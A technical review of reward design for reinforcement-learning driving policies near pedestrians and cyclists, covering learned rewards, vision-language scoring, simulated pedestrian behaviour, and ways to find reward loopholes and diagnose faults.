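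Modelling only one of the two parties can distort the learned reward weights. Suppose a cyclist rides straight towards a pedestrian, expecting the pedestrian to stop. A method that treats the pedestrian's path as fixed may infer that the cyclist doesn't mind passing close to people. *Diversity in Action* (2020) instead chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded actions of both car and pedestrian as probable as possible. *Markov-game modeling of cyclist-pedestrian interactions in shared spaces* (Alsaleh and Sayed, 2021) also models both parties. Mah'd Alsaleh's 2021 thesis, *Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions*, compared the two approaches on paths recorded in three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York. Modelling both parties predicted their behaviour and evasive actions significantly more accurately. However, the rewards in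 these last two works describe how cyclists and pedestrians treat each other, so a designer can't simply copy them into a car's reward.

Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous moments, so some researchers use near misses. Nasernejad studied those between pedestrians and vehicles in *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms*, and *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* covers those involving motorcyclists. The maximum-entropy method assumes that people mostly do what they want, so a mistake that led to a near miss can look like a preference for getting close.

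The recovered reward also depends on the method and the training run. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fitted two inverse reinforcement learning methods to the choices of the same 52 people in a pedestrian task. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75. Repeated runs of the same method correlated at only 0.80 to 0.85, so much of the disagreement came from variation between runs. Some ambiguity would remain even with perfect data, because potential-based shaping changes a reward without changing the best policy.

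### Comparing driving clips

People can also judge driving that nobody has demonstrated. In *preference learning*, they watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward that gives the preferred clips higher returns. The usual formula is the one used for the drivers above, applied to the viewers' choices. If 80 of 100 viewers prefer the clip in which the car waits, that clip's return is about 1.4 points higher than the other's. The designer still has to decide who watches and from what viewpoint, because a pass that looks smooth from the driver's seat may frighten someone watching from the kerb.

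The main drawback is the number of judgements people must make. In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) consider this effort impractical for many applications, particularly driving.

A cheaper option is to have a language model write the code for a reward function and revise it in response to human feedback. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that an earlier method, Revolve, had produced this way. They trained policies in a CARLA town with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. The Revolve policy completed 40% of its test trips and averaged 0.6 collisions per trip, the same as a policy with a hand-written reward for smooth driving. Its collisions were faster, averaging 10.3 km/h compared with 6.1 km/h. This is weak evidence against human feedback in general, because the researchers reused an existing reward function without collecting new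 feedback on driving near pedestrians and cyclists.

### Adding half an hour of human driving to self-play

In self-play, policies can learn habits that work among themselves but don't suit people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) corrected this with 30 minutes of recorded driving, taken from 200 nine-second scenes. Their reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

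They first trained a network, the *anchor*, to copy the recorded drivers. They then trained the policy by self-play, adding a penalty for departing from the anchor:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

Here $\tau(a \mid o)$ and $\pi(a \mid o)$ are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy choose action $a$ after observation $o$, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. Suppose the anchor brakes 80% of the time when someone approaches a crossing. A policy that brakes 10% of the time gets a penalty of about 0.10, one that brakes half the time gets about 0.015, and one that matches the anchor gets none. Because the penalty is computed from these action probabilities, the designer does not have to define what the person's approach means.

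Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. They also tested a policy that learned mainly by copying 52 days of driving.

| Result | Self-play only | Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | Copying 52 days of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination without collision or leaving road | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
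| Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| At-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The human data reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds, although the car left the road more often. It also lengthened the average trip from 38 steps to 64. In the videos, the policies with human data kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded at intersections.

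The study doesn't give separate results for pedestrians and cyclists, and readers can't infer them from its severity measure, which is the change in the car's own speed at impact. That change is tiny when the car hits someone as light as a pedestrian. The share of at-fault collisions above 15 mph on this measure fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, but a 1,500 kg car would have to hit a standing 75 kg pedestrian at about 460 km/h to reach that threshold.

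The anchor imitated only car drivers, but the policy controlled every road user during training, including pedestrians and cyclists. The penalty therefore seems to have made the simulated pedestrians move more like cars. A designer who wants courtesy towards pedestrians would do better to use recordings with many pedestrian encounters and a separate anchor for each type of road user.

### Scoring camera images against a text

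A *vision-language model* is trained on images and text. One such model, CLIP, converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the sentence describes the image. This similarity can serve as a reward. The designer needs only a sentence and a model already trained on captioned images, not recordings of good driving.

"Drive safely" is a poor sentence for this purpose because safe driving has no particular appearance. Ye and colleagues therefore described what to avoid. Their method, LORD, uses the reward

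$$r_t = 1 - \text{similarity}(\text{observation}_t,\ \text{"a collision is happening"})$$

If the similarity is 0.3 for a crash and 0.2 for an open road, the reward is 0.7 for the crash and 0.8 for the open road. They tested the idea on a simulated motorway with no pedestrians or cyclists. The simulator drew cars as plain rectangles, so they replaced the rectangles with realistic pictures of cars and changed the sentence to describe a white car colliding with a blue one.

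A car parked on an open road also receives a reward of 0.8 at every step. When Huang and colleagues retrained LORD in their CARLA town, the car travelled an average of only 4 metres per test trip and never reached its destination.

DriveVLM-RL adds sentences that change with the scene. One part of its score compares an overhead image with two fixed sentences, a good one ("The road is clear with no car accidents") and a bad one ("Two cars have collided with each other on the road"). This part is half the similarity to the good sentence minus half the similarity to the bad one.

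The second part starts only when a detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal in the front camera image. A larger vision-language model then examines the last few images and picks one of ten descriptions, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". This description replaces the bad sentence. CLIP compares the current image with it, and the result is added to the first score.

The total $S$ sets a target speed:

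$$v^* = v_{\max}\cdot\frac{S + 0.1}{0.3}$$

with $S$ limited to the range from −0.1 to 0.2. Suppose the top speed $v_{\max}$ is 30 km/h. A clear road with a score of 0.14 gives a target of 24 km/h. If a cyclist appears and the second part adds −0.09, the target falls to 15 km/h. The reward for matching this speed is then multiplied by factors for lane position, heading and stability. DriveVLM-RL is thus a version of the target speed that falls near people, with a model in place of the hand-written rule. The models run only during training, so they don't slow down the finished policy.

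### Training with no penalty for hitting people

Huang and colleagues tested whether this score could protect people by itself. They removed the penalty for hitting people or vehicles. The episode continued after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, but ended after it hit a vehicle. They compared DriveVLM-RL with the hand-written reward for smooth driving (ChatScene-PPO) and their own earlier method (VLM-RL), which uses only the two fixed sentences about car accidents. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the spread between runs. "People" means pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

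| Method | Collisions with people during training | Share of last 100 episodes with such a collision | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 556 ± 11 | 32.7% ± 9.3 | 81.3% | 1,390 m |
| VLM-RL | 608 ± 35 | 33.7% ± 4.7 | 17.0% | 1,024 m |
| DriveVLM-RL | 476 ± 176 | 27.3% ± 3.2 | 23.0% | 865 m |

VLM-RL was the best at avoiding vehicles but the worst at avoiding people, and the two sentences it uses for its reward explain much of this. An image of the car about to hit a cyclist may well fit "clear with no car accidents", since no two cars have collided, so CLIP is unlikely to score it lower than an image of an empty road. A single overhead image also can't show that a pedestrian is starting to step off the kerb. DriveVLM-RL keeps the two sentences but adds others that name pedestrians and cyclists, and it uses several images to choose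 between them.

VLM-RL may also have learned to avoid vehicles partly because of the experiment's rules, regardless of what its sentences described. A car that hit a vehicle lost the rest of the episode's reward, while a car that hit a person lost nothing. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new sentences from the effect of using several images. Training VLM-RL with a sentence about a car hitting a pedestrian would help separate them.

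DriveVLM-RL had 22% fewer collisions with people than VLM-RL and 14% fewer than ChatScene-PPO. Huang and colleagues call this a decisive advantage, but the spread between DriveVLM-RL's three runs was larger than either difference. Its episodes were also shorter. Dividing the distance per episode by the share of episodes with a collision gives one episode with a collision every 3.2 km for DriveVLM-RL, 3.0 km for VLM-RL and 4.3 km for ChatScene-PPO. This rough calculation ignores repeated collisions within an episode, but it suggests that DriveVLM-RL did only slightly better than VLM-RL and worse than ChatScene-PPO.

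On the test routes, DriveVLM-RL averaged 0.20 collisions per trip, compared with 0.13 for VLM-RL and 0.53 for ChatScene-PPO. Over ten routes and three runs, that is about 6, 4 and 16 collisions, counting all road users. DriveVLM-RL's average collision speed was 0.7 km/h, compared with 4.6 and 3.9 km/h for the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that the car had already braked before contact. In some of these collisions, someone could also have ridden into a nearly stationary car.

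The experiment was done because a car can't learn from collisions on real roads. But the car hit people 476 times during training, so this method still needs a simulator, where using a collision penalty harms nobody. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of words matters than that a designer can omit the penalty.

### Learning from imperfect drivers and models

Human drivers often fail to yield, and a policy trained on a reward learned from their driving can yield even less often. If 40 out of 100 recorded drivers yield, the best-fitting reward scores yielding 0.4 points lower than driving on, so a policy that maximises this reward never yields in that situation.

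One way to avoid learning bad habits from human drivers is to choose which drivers to copy. Cornelisse and colleagues copied only the expert drivers of Waymo's recording vehicles, because they had no guarantee that the surrounding traffic drove well. The policy can also outperform the people it learns from. The anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving completed 37% of the test scenes without a collision or leaving the road, while the policy trained with it completed 97%. However, reinforcement learning corrects only what the reward measures, and their reward has no term for yielding, so training would do little to correct an anchor that drives past people at crossings. Where the law is clear, the designer should keep an explicit penalty for failing to yield and use human data for matters such as how early to slow down. Preference comparisons could also help, since viewers can favour yielding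 even if most drivers don't yield.

Scoring models make mistakes too. When Huang and colleagues ran the larger model on every image, it sometimes warned of a vehicle that might suddenly appear on a clear road. The share of successful test trips fell from 57% to 30%, and collisions rose from 0.20 to 0.50 per trip, although they trained this version only once. To reduce false alarms, they call the model only when the detector finds someone and restrict it to ten descriptions. This doesn't help with a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whom the detector can't see. The policy also learns from the models' mistakes during training, so removing the models afterwards doesn't undo the effect.

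A policy can also exploit a flawed score. Huang and colleagues trained another version, also once, using only the image score, without the factors for speed, lane position and heading. The car could then earn a high score by hardly moving. This version had the fewest collisions, 0.10 per trip, but it completed only 40% of its trips, and its collisions happened at an average of 9.5 km/h, compared with 1.8 km/h for the full method. Multiplying the score by the driving factors reduces the reward for hardly moving, and Knox and colleagues' comparison with a parked car can reveal similar flaws before training. The collision penalty should stay at full strength alongside any learned score, because it depends on the simulator's record of contact, which a misleading image can't change.

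## Choosing the simulated pedestrians and cyclists

Collisions in the simulator depend on what the pedestrian does as well as what the car does, so the same reward can produce quite different policies depending on how simulated pedestrians behave. Suppose someone has stepped into the road, braking for them loses 4 points of progress, and hitting them loses 100. If simulated pedestrians never react, the car hits everyone it doesn't brake for, so training favours braking. If they jump back 97 times in 100, driving on loses only 3 points on average, so training favours driving on. Training favours driving on whenever pedestrians jump back more than 96 times in 100, and a realistic simulation could exceed that figure because real people are good at jumping out of the way.

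Simulated pedestrians who never react to the car can make it too cautious. If anyone at the kerb may walk out whatever the car does, the car learns to stop and wait until they have gone. A real pedestrian may be waiting for the car to pass, in which case neither moves.

| Simulated road user | Reaction to the car | Fault the car may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | None | Waiting for people who would have let it go |
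| Scripted | Follows a fixed rule | Driving that works only with that rule |
| Modelled on real people | Often gives way to a fast, close car | Pressing on until people give way |
| Adversarial | Tries to get hit | Hardly moving near people |
| Trained with the car | Does whatever its own reward favours | Relying on cooperation that people may not offer |

### Recorded and scripted road users

In replayed traffic, pedestrians follow real paths at real speeds, but their paths don't change when the car drives differently from the recorded driver. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) inspected all 15 collisions that their policy, Gigaflow, had in 1,118 scenes in the nuPlan simulator. In four, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was standing still or swerving out of the way. Nine others were unavoidable, for example because another road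 user appeared inside the car's outline.

If a simulated pedestrian or cyclist hits a stationary car in a test, an assessor can discount the collision. In training, the car would receive the full penalty each time, and it could avoid this only by keeping away from places where people walk. A designer can waive the penalty if the car has been stationary for about a second before the collision. A much shorter period would also excuse a car that stops abruptly in front of someone.

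Designers can script simulated pedestrians to follow any rule they write. Crosato and colleagues, for example, used a reckless pedestrian early in training. A simulator's default rules may be poor, though. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* that CARLA's standard pedestrians gave way in fewer than 20% of dangerous encounters at every combination of car speed and distance.

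### Pedestrians modelled on real conflicts

Pu and colleagues built a more realistic pedestrian in two stages. They first trained one network for the driver and one for the pedestrian on 336 real encounters, filmed by drone, in which the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. They then trained both networks further in CARLA, with a 200-point penalty for a collision, 100 points for arriving and a term for keeping to realistic speeds. Afterward, they used the finished networks to generate 198,157 dangerous encounters between a right-turning car and a pedestrian at two intersections.

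Fifty-one people with a background in transport rated clips for realism on a five-point scale, and seven were excluded because their ratings looked careless or biased. The generated clips scored 3.96 to 4.08, compared with 2.29 to 2.57 for standard CARLA, and on average came within 0.01 points of clips made from real encounters. The new pedestrian gave way more than 60% of the time when the car was within 5 metres and moving faster than 2.5 m/s. All the encounters involve turning cars, so they provide little evidence of how people react to a car at 50 km/h on a straight road.

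Pu and colleagues suggest freezing the pedestrian network and training a driving policy against it, but they did not train one. Every policy that Crosato and colleagues trained only with a cautious pedestrian became aggressive. Similarly, a policy trained with a realistic pedestrian who gives way to fast, close cars could learn to intimidate people. A penalty for making people with priority slow down or step back would counter this, so designers who use realistic pedestrians should include one.

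### Pedestrians who try to get hit

Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023), in *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, trained a pedestrian to cause the worst collision it could. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{10}{1+d_t} & \text{when moving towards the car} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{10}{1+d_t} - 1 & \text{when moving away} \\[2ex] 10\,\Delta p & \text{in a collision} \end{cases}$$

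where $d_t$ is the distance to the car and $\Delta p$ is the change in the pedestrian's momentum on impact. The pedestrian walks at 2 m/s and chooses only its direction. The car approaches at 7 m/s and follows a simple rule: it brakes when the pedestrian is on the road and less than 10 metres away. Even at the gentler of the two braking rates in the paper, 2.5 m/s², it can stop in 9.8 metres.

The simulated pedestrian exploited a loophole in this rule by staying off the road until the car was too close to stop, then turning and walking straight at it.

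| Pedestrian | Average momentum change on impact |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for momentum | 474 kg·m/s |
| Guided by a formula of attracting and repelling forces | 376 kg·m/s |
| Rewarded equally for any collision | 286 kg·m/s |

The pedestrian rewards in the first and third rows differ in whether they depend on the severity of the collision, like the speed-dependent and flat collision penalties for the car. The severity-based reward produced impacts with 66% more momentum than the flat one, although the two pedestrians' other reward terms also differed.

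Chen and colleagues used the pedestrian to find weaknesses and did not train a car against it. Training a car against it could easily make the car too cautious. A pedestrian determined to be hit can step into the side of any car that passes within reach, so the only safe policy is to stay well away.

Asymmetric self-play offers a compromise. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes it as a method in which a teacher policy creates scenarios that are difficult for the driving policy but still solvable. Solvability matters because the driving policy learns nothing useful from a collision that no driver could have avoided. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* reports significantly fewer collisions in ordinary traffic and in unusual scenarios kept out of training.

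### Pedestrians who learn alongside the car

The pedestrians in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* learn only when to go and when to wait, while a route planner chooses their path. Each has a hidden probability, between 0 and 25%, of crossing away from the markings each time it decides to go. The pedestrians earn 2 points per metre of progress, 5 for each waypoint and 0.3 for waiting near a fast-approaching car, and they lose 25 for a collision.

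That last term, a bonus that real people don't get, largely explains why they learned to wait. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s earns 0.3 points per 0.1-second step. If the bonus also accrues at every step, waiting earns as much as walking, and the pedestrian can still collect the reward for progress afterwards.

The study also trained a car with pedestrians who never wait, and tested each car with both kinds of pedestrian. Each row covers 500 trips. Every trip ends in one of the three ways, so the last column is the remainder.

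| Car trained with | Car tested with | Arrived | Collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who never wait | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Pedestrians who never wait | Learned pedestrians | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Learned pedestrians | Pedestrians who never wait | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Learned pedestrians | Learned pedestrians | 78% | 14% | 8% |

Joint training cut the collision rate by 30%, from 20% to 14%, and the changes to the pedestrians and the car both contributed. Changing either one alone lowered the rate to 16%. A four-point difference could be chance in samples of this size, but the rise in the car's arrivals from 65% to 76% is too large for that. The car trained with pedestrians who never wait also ran out of time about twice as often. This fits the prediction that such pedestrians teach a car to wait too long, though the study doesn't trace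 the cause of the delays.

### Gigaflow and randomised reward weights

Gigaflow uses joint training at a far larger scale. Its policy drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, on variations of eight maps with up to 150 road users at a time. The reward covers reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and limiting harsh acceleration.

Each road user receives its own random weights for these terms. The network that controls it takes the weights as an input, but no other road user can observe them. Suppose braking loses 4 points and the collision penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If a road user is certain to collide unless it brakes, there is a 4% chance that its penalty is below 4 points and it gains by not braking. The car can't tell which road users have such low penalties, so it has to learn to leave some room for every road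 user. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The designer can set the weights after training, as Sisask and colleagues did for their tests.

During training, one network controlled Gigaflow's vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, note that a script controlled the pedestrians in a later test of Gigaflow's realism. They also note that all of Gigaflow's road users share one motion model, based on a steered bicycle. A pedestrian who moves this way can't turn on the spot. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes the simulator used for SHRED, makes the same criticism and adds that Gigaflow's maps are all synthetic.

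According to *SPACeR* (2025), policies trained only with each other may also fail to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues' policy failed to coordinate with CARLA's rule-based traffic. When it tried to pass one vehicle while another was approaching, it and the approaching vehicle both braked, and neither then cleared the way.

### SHRED's separate rewards

SHRED, released in October 2026, trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together from scratch, without recorded driving. Each type has its own reward, with weights drawn at random from these ranges:

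| Term | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collision penalty | 2–4, doubled for hitting a pedestrian | 0.5–2 | 1–3 |
| Penalty per second on the road away from a crossing | None | 0.5–2 | None |
| Speed above which a penalty applies | None | 1.5–2.5 m/s | 5–8 m/s |
| Position on the road | Lane centre | None | Bonus for riding near the edge |

The car's collision penalty also rises with the car's speed. The penalty is no larger for hitting a cyclist than for hitting another car, which is hard to justify because a cyclist has as little protection as a pedestrian. The car's reward has no term for giving way.

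With these weights, a pedestrian loses more points for crossing a 7-metre road away from a crossing (2.5 to 10, for 5 seconds at 1.4 m/s) than for being hit by a car (at most 2). Such crossings should therefore be rare in training, although Chang and colleagues call the road penalty soft and say it allows occasional jaywalking. Most US pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections, so a designer who adopts this reward should consider lowering the road penalty and raising the penalty for being hit.

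Each type also moves differently. Pedestrians can stop instantly and turn at up to about 115 degrees per second, so turning around takes them about 1.6 seconds. Their top speed is 3 m/s, so the simulation can't include a child sprinting into the road. Cyclists steer and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Cars have the same braking limit but reach it gradually.

To see whether this variety helps the car, Chang and colleagues trained a second policy with the same maps, vehicle motion and vehicle rewards, but with no cyclists and with pedestrians that followed scripts for crossing and jaywalking. They tested both policies on InterPlan, a set of difficult scenes that includes jaywalkers, overtaking, roadworks and accident sites.

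| Training | 80 official scenes | All 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians, no cyclists | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| Learned pedestrians and cyclists | 67.50 | 70.14 |

The vehicle reward was the same in both cases, so the 13-point gain on the official scenes came from the change in the other road users. The gain put SHRED above the best rule-based planner in the comparison, which scored 63.66. If the 80 official scenes are among the 335 and all scenes count equally, the two policies scored about 71.0 and 70.6 on the remaining 255. In that case, almost all of the benefit is in the 80 official scenes, which focus on difficult interactions.

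The experiment replaced the pedestrians and added cyclists at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more. The score also combines several aspects of driving, so it doesn't show how many people the car hit. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage when the driving policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles in training. That experiment added no learned pedestrians or cyclists, so its result is compatible with SHRED's, but it suggests that self-play among cars alone is not enough.

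Chang and colleagues also measured how closely SHRED's road users match recorded ones, using a Waymo benchmark on which higher scores are better. SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. When all of SHRED's road users had the same motion and rewards, its score fell to 0.604. On the benchmark's 2024 version, the same change lowered realism from 0.742 to 0.699 for vehicles but only from 0.672 to 0.668 for cyclists, so treating cyclists differently made them little more realistic. A model that learned from recorded traffic scored higher overall than SHRED, at 0.752 against 0.721.

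Chang and colleagues acknowledge that rules missing from the rewards, such as the finer points of right of way, may not emerge from self-play. They have not tested SHRED on real roads. They also note that the realism score measures agreement with recordings, not whether the behaviour is valid.

### Choosing a mix and testing it

SHRED's result favours using pedestrians and cyclists that learn for most of the training, each with their own rewards and way of moving. The designer should also add a few difficult but solvable encounters and some pedestrians and cyclists who never react, because real people are sometimes looking at a phone. The proportions matter. In the study with 12 pedestrians, the car's collision rate rose only from 15% to 18% as the share of crossings away from the markings rose from 0 to 30%, but it reached 28% at a share of 50%.

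A policy can still fail with a kind of pedestrian that the mix leaves out. *Cognitive Level-k Meta-Learning for Safe and Pedestrian-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Lei and Zhu, 2022) demonstrates this with a theory that ranks people by how far ahead they reason about others. A level-0 pedestrian ignores the car, a level-1 pedestrian responds to a car that ignores them, and a level-2 car responds to a level-1 pedestrian.

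Lei and Zhu first trained a car in CARLA with three level-0 pedestrians, who started 30 metres ahead. One accelerated to 3 km/h, another to 5 km/h, and the third moved at random. The car adjusted its policy to each type during the trip, and had fewer collisions and shorter trips than with an ordinary policy. However, the simulator gave it the pedestrian's type, which no real car would have. The results were much worse with a level-1 pedestrian, who reacted to the car. Another 1,000 episodes of training with that pedestrian lowered the collision rate significantly, but Lei and Zhu show the rates only in graphs, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

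A designer can run the same check on any policy by keeping one type of pedestrian out of training and then repeating the test scenes with it. The new type should differ in how it reacts to cars, not just in how fast it walks. If the training pedestrians waited for fast cars, the test should include someone who walks out without looking, and the designer should count collisions. If the training pedestrians never reacted to cars, the test should include someone who stands at the kerb until the car has passed, and the designer should count trips that run out of time. Reliably telling a collision rate of 16% from one of 20% takes about 1,450 trips with each type of pedestrian.

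## Testing the policy and tracing faults to the reward

A test with an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian can show that a policy drives badly, but the designer still has to find out why. The cause may be the reward, the simulator, perception or the training run, so it makes sense to do the quickest checks first. Scoring a trip by hand takes minutes, while each of Sisask and colleagues' training runs took 8 to 10 days.

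1. Write out the whole training problem: every reward term, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rules that end an episode.
2. Score hand-made trips with the reward before any training.
3. Train several policies that differ only in their random starting point, and record each reward term separately.
4. Test them in fixed scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, using measures that are independent of the reward.
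5. Trace each fault to the reward, the simulator, perception or incomplete learning. Change only that, and return to step 2.

Published papers often omit the first step. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only one fully described all four items. Without the discount factor and the time step, a reader can't work out how much a collision three seconds ahead lowers the return.

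The hand-made trips should include the parked, crashed and completed trips from the preference and indifference tests. The designer should add a good and a bad version of each important encounter, such as an early and a late stop, or a pass at a lawful distance and one that is too close. A list of positions and speeds in a spreadsheet is enough to describe each trip.

### Scoring a bad trip against a corrected copy

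Knox and colleagues propose a test to use after a policy has behaved badly. The designer copies the recorded trip, changes the copy just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole, and more training will reinforce the behaviour.

Suppose a reward deducts 1 point per second of travel, 100 points for a collision, and 30 points if any part of the car is on a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The car is travelling at 8 m/s and must cover 24 metres to clear the crossing. A pedestrian will step onto it in 2.5 seconds. At a steady 8 m/s, the car would take 3 seconds and incur the 30-point penalty. The trained policy instead accelerates at 2 m/s², reaches about 46 km/h, and avoids the penalty by clearing the crossing after 2.3 seconds, about 0.2 seconds before the pedestrian steps onto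 it.

In the corrected copy, the car brakes at the point where the original accelerated. It stops a metre short of the crossing, waits for the person to cross, then accelerates to the same speed as the original. All the trips end 60 metres from the start.

| Trip | Time | Fine | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up and clears the crossing | 5.2 s | 0 | −5.2 |
| Keeps to 8 m/s and drives through | 7.5 s | 30 | −37.5 |
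| Brakes and waits | 14.2 s | 0 | −14.2 |

The penalty discourages driving through at a steady speed, but speeding up scores 9 points more than waiting. A larger penalty would not change this, because a car that speeds up never incurs it.

The designer could instead base the fine on a car travelling at the target speed for that place, here 8 m/s. If such a car would still have been on the crossing when the pedestrian arrived, any car that goes first is fined. Speeding up then scores −35.2, so waiting scores higher. The designer should also score a harmless trip with the new rule, such as one where the nearest pedestrian is 10 seconds away, to check that it incurs no fine.

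A single recorded trip can mislead if its outcome depended on luck. The car hit nobody, but it might have hit someone who walked slightly faster. Running both versions many times with different walking speeds gives a fairer comparison. Ignoring occasional fines, speeding up has the higher average return under the original reward unless it hits someone in more than about 9% of attempts. The designer should also repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training, since the policy learned to maximise the discounted return.

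### Missing terms, redundant terms and trial and error

Failing the loophole test points to a flaw in the reward. Knox and colleagues also list several warning signs that justify a closer look but don't prove that anything is wrong.

Some faults come from a term missing from the reward. For example, a policy rewarded for progress can accelerate violently if the reward has no term for passenger comfort. Sisask and colleagues left out a penalty for running stop signs because their map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. They later watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The number of violations alone would not have shown how many were dangerous.

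Redundant terms measure the same outcome twice. In Knox and colleagues' example, one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, so damage to the car counts in both. A car approaching a pedestrian may lose points for closeness, low time to collision and excess speed. Each weight can look modest even when the total makes the car stop for anyone on the pavement. If the separate records from step 3 show two terms rising and falling together in nearly every encounter, the terms probably overlap.

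The third warning is that reward weights chosen by trial and error may suit only the scenarios, training method and training time used to choose them. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the policy drove satisfactorily. A designer may, for instance, choose weights after short runs and then train the final policy for much longer, giving it more time to learn to exploit loopholes. Comparisons between training methods also favour the one used for tuning.

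Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping terms that are separate from the main reward, and may correct the main reward when a test reveals a mistake about what it should measure. Suppose a car keeps stopping for people at a bus stop beside a crossing. The designer could keep lowering the penalty for not yielding until the car moves, but this is the kind of tuning they warn against, and it weakens protection at every other crossing. Rewriting the penalty to cover only people who want to cross would correct what the reward measures. In either case, the designer should reserve some scenarios for a final test and never tune on them.

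### Finding the cause of a fault

If the corrected trip already scores higher than the bad one, the reward ranks the two correctly, and the designer should look for the fault elsewhere, changing one thing at a time.

To check the simulator, the designer can rerun the scene with a different kind of pedestrian or different vehicle behaviour. Sisask and colleagues' policies at first made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. During training, the researchers varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10%, which fixed the problem more directly than any change to the reward would have.

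To check perception, the designer can give the policy the exact positions of everyone in the scene. If the fault disappears, the policy was missing information. In CARLA, the recorded outlines of lamp posts extend over the lane, so Sisask and colleagues left the posts out of the policy's observations, and the car occasionally hit them. A larger penalty can't teach a car to avoid something it doesn't observe. Their policy also receives no label distinguishing people from vehicles, so it has to infer the difference from size and speed. The effect of a higher penalty for hitting people would depend on that inference.

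Incomplete learning is the likely cause if the policy had the information it needed and still earned less than the hand-made trip. The designer can test this by starting a new training run from a policy that already behaves well in the scene. If the policy keeps the good behaviour, the earlier run had not found it. If the policy loses it, the reward or the simulator probably favours the faulty behaviour. This diagnosis requires the return, which only three of the eight papers with reward shaping reported. Knox and colleagues note that without it, readers cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from imperfect training.

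If a policy takes its reward weights as inputs, testers can also vary a weight and see whether a fault changes. Sisask and colleagues found that vehicles with a low weight on the penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising that weight above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. Any departures that remain above that level have some other cause. They also found that 49% of training collisions involved a vehicle with a collision weight below a tenth of the maximum, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs of vehicles would include one. Collision counts from training are therefore a poor guide to how a car tested at full weight will perform.

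The table lists common symptoms. The causes in the middle column can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Never moving | Collision penalty too large for the policy's current skill; no charge for delay; pedestrians who never let the car go | Score a parked and a completed trip; rerun with an empty road |
| Creeping | Closeness penalty that keeps falling as the car slows; overlapping safety terms; false detections | Score the same pass at 2, 4 and 8 m/s; rerun with exact positions |
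| Late braking | Braking penalty too large; discounting too steep; hidden pedestrian; too few collisions in training | Score an early and a late stop; rerun with the pedestrian visible throughout |
| Rushing past | Closeness penalty charged by the second; fine that the car can outrun; pedestrians who jump back | Score a fast and a slow pass; rerun with a pedestrian who doesn't react |
| Evading a penalty zone | Penalty tied to a line or area that the car can drive around | Move the edge of the zone and see whether the car's path moves with it |
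| Close overtaking | Lane penalties larger than the gap penalty; gap measured between centres | Score a lawful and a close pass |
| No sensible behaviour after a collision | Training episodes end at the impact | Start a test with a person touching or under the car |

### Over-caution

A car that stops for no reason can look safe in a test that counts only collisions. To find needless stops, the designer can run each scene in four versions: with nobody there, with someone facing away from the road, with someone waiting for the car to pass, and with someone crossing. If the waiting person has no priority, the car needs to yield only in the last version. A stop on the empty road suggests a false detection or a reward that favours standing still. If the car's only needless stop is for the waiting person, it may have trained with pedestrians who never waited for it to pass.

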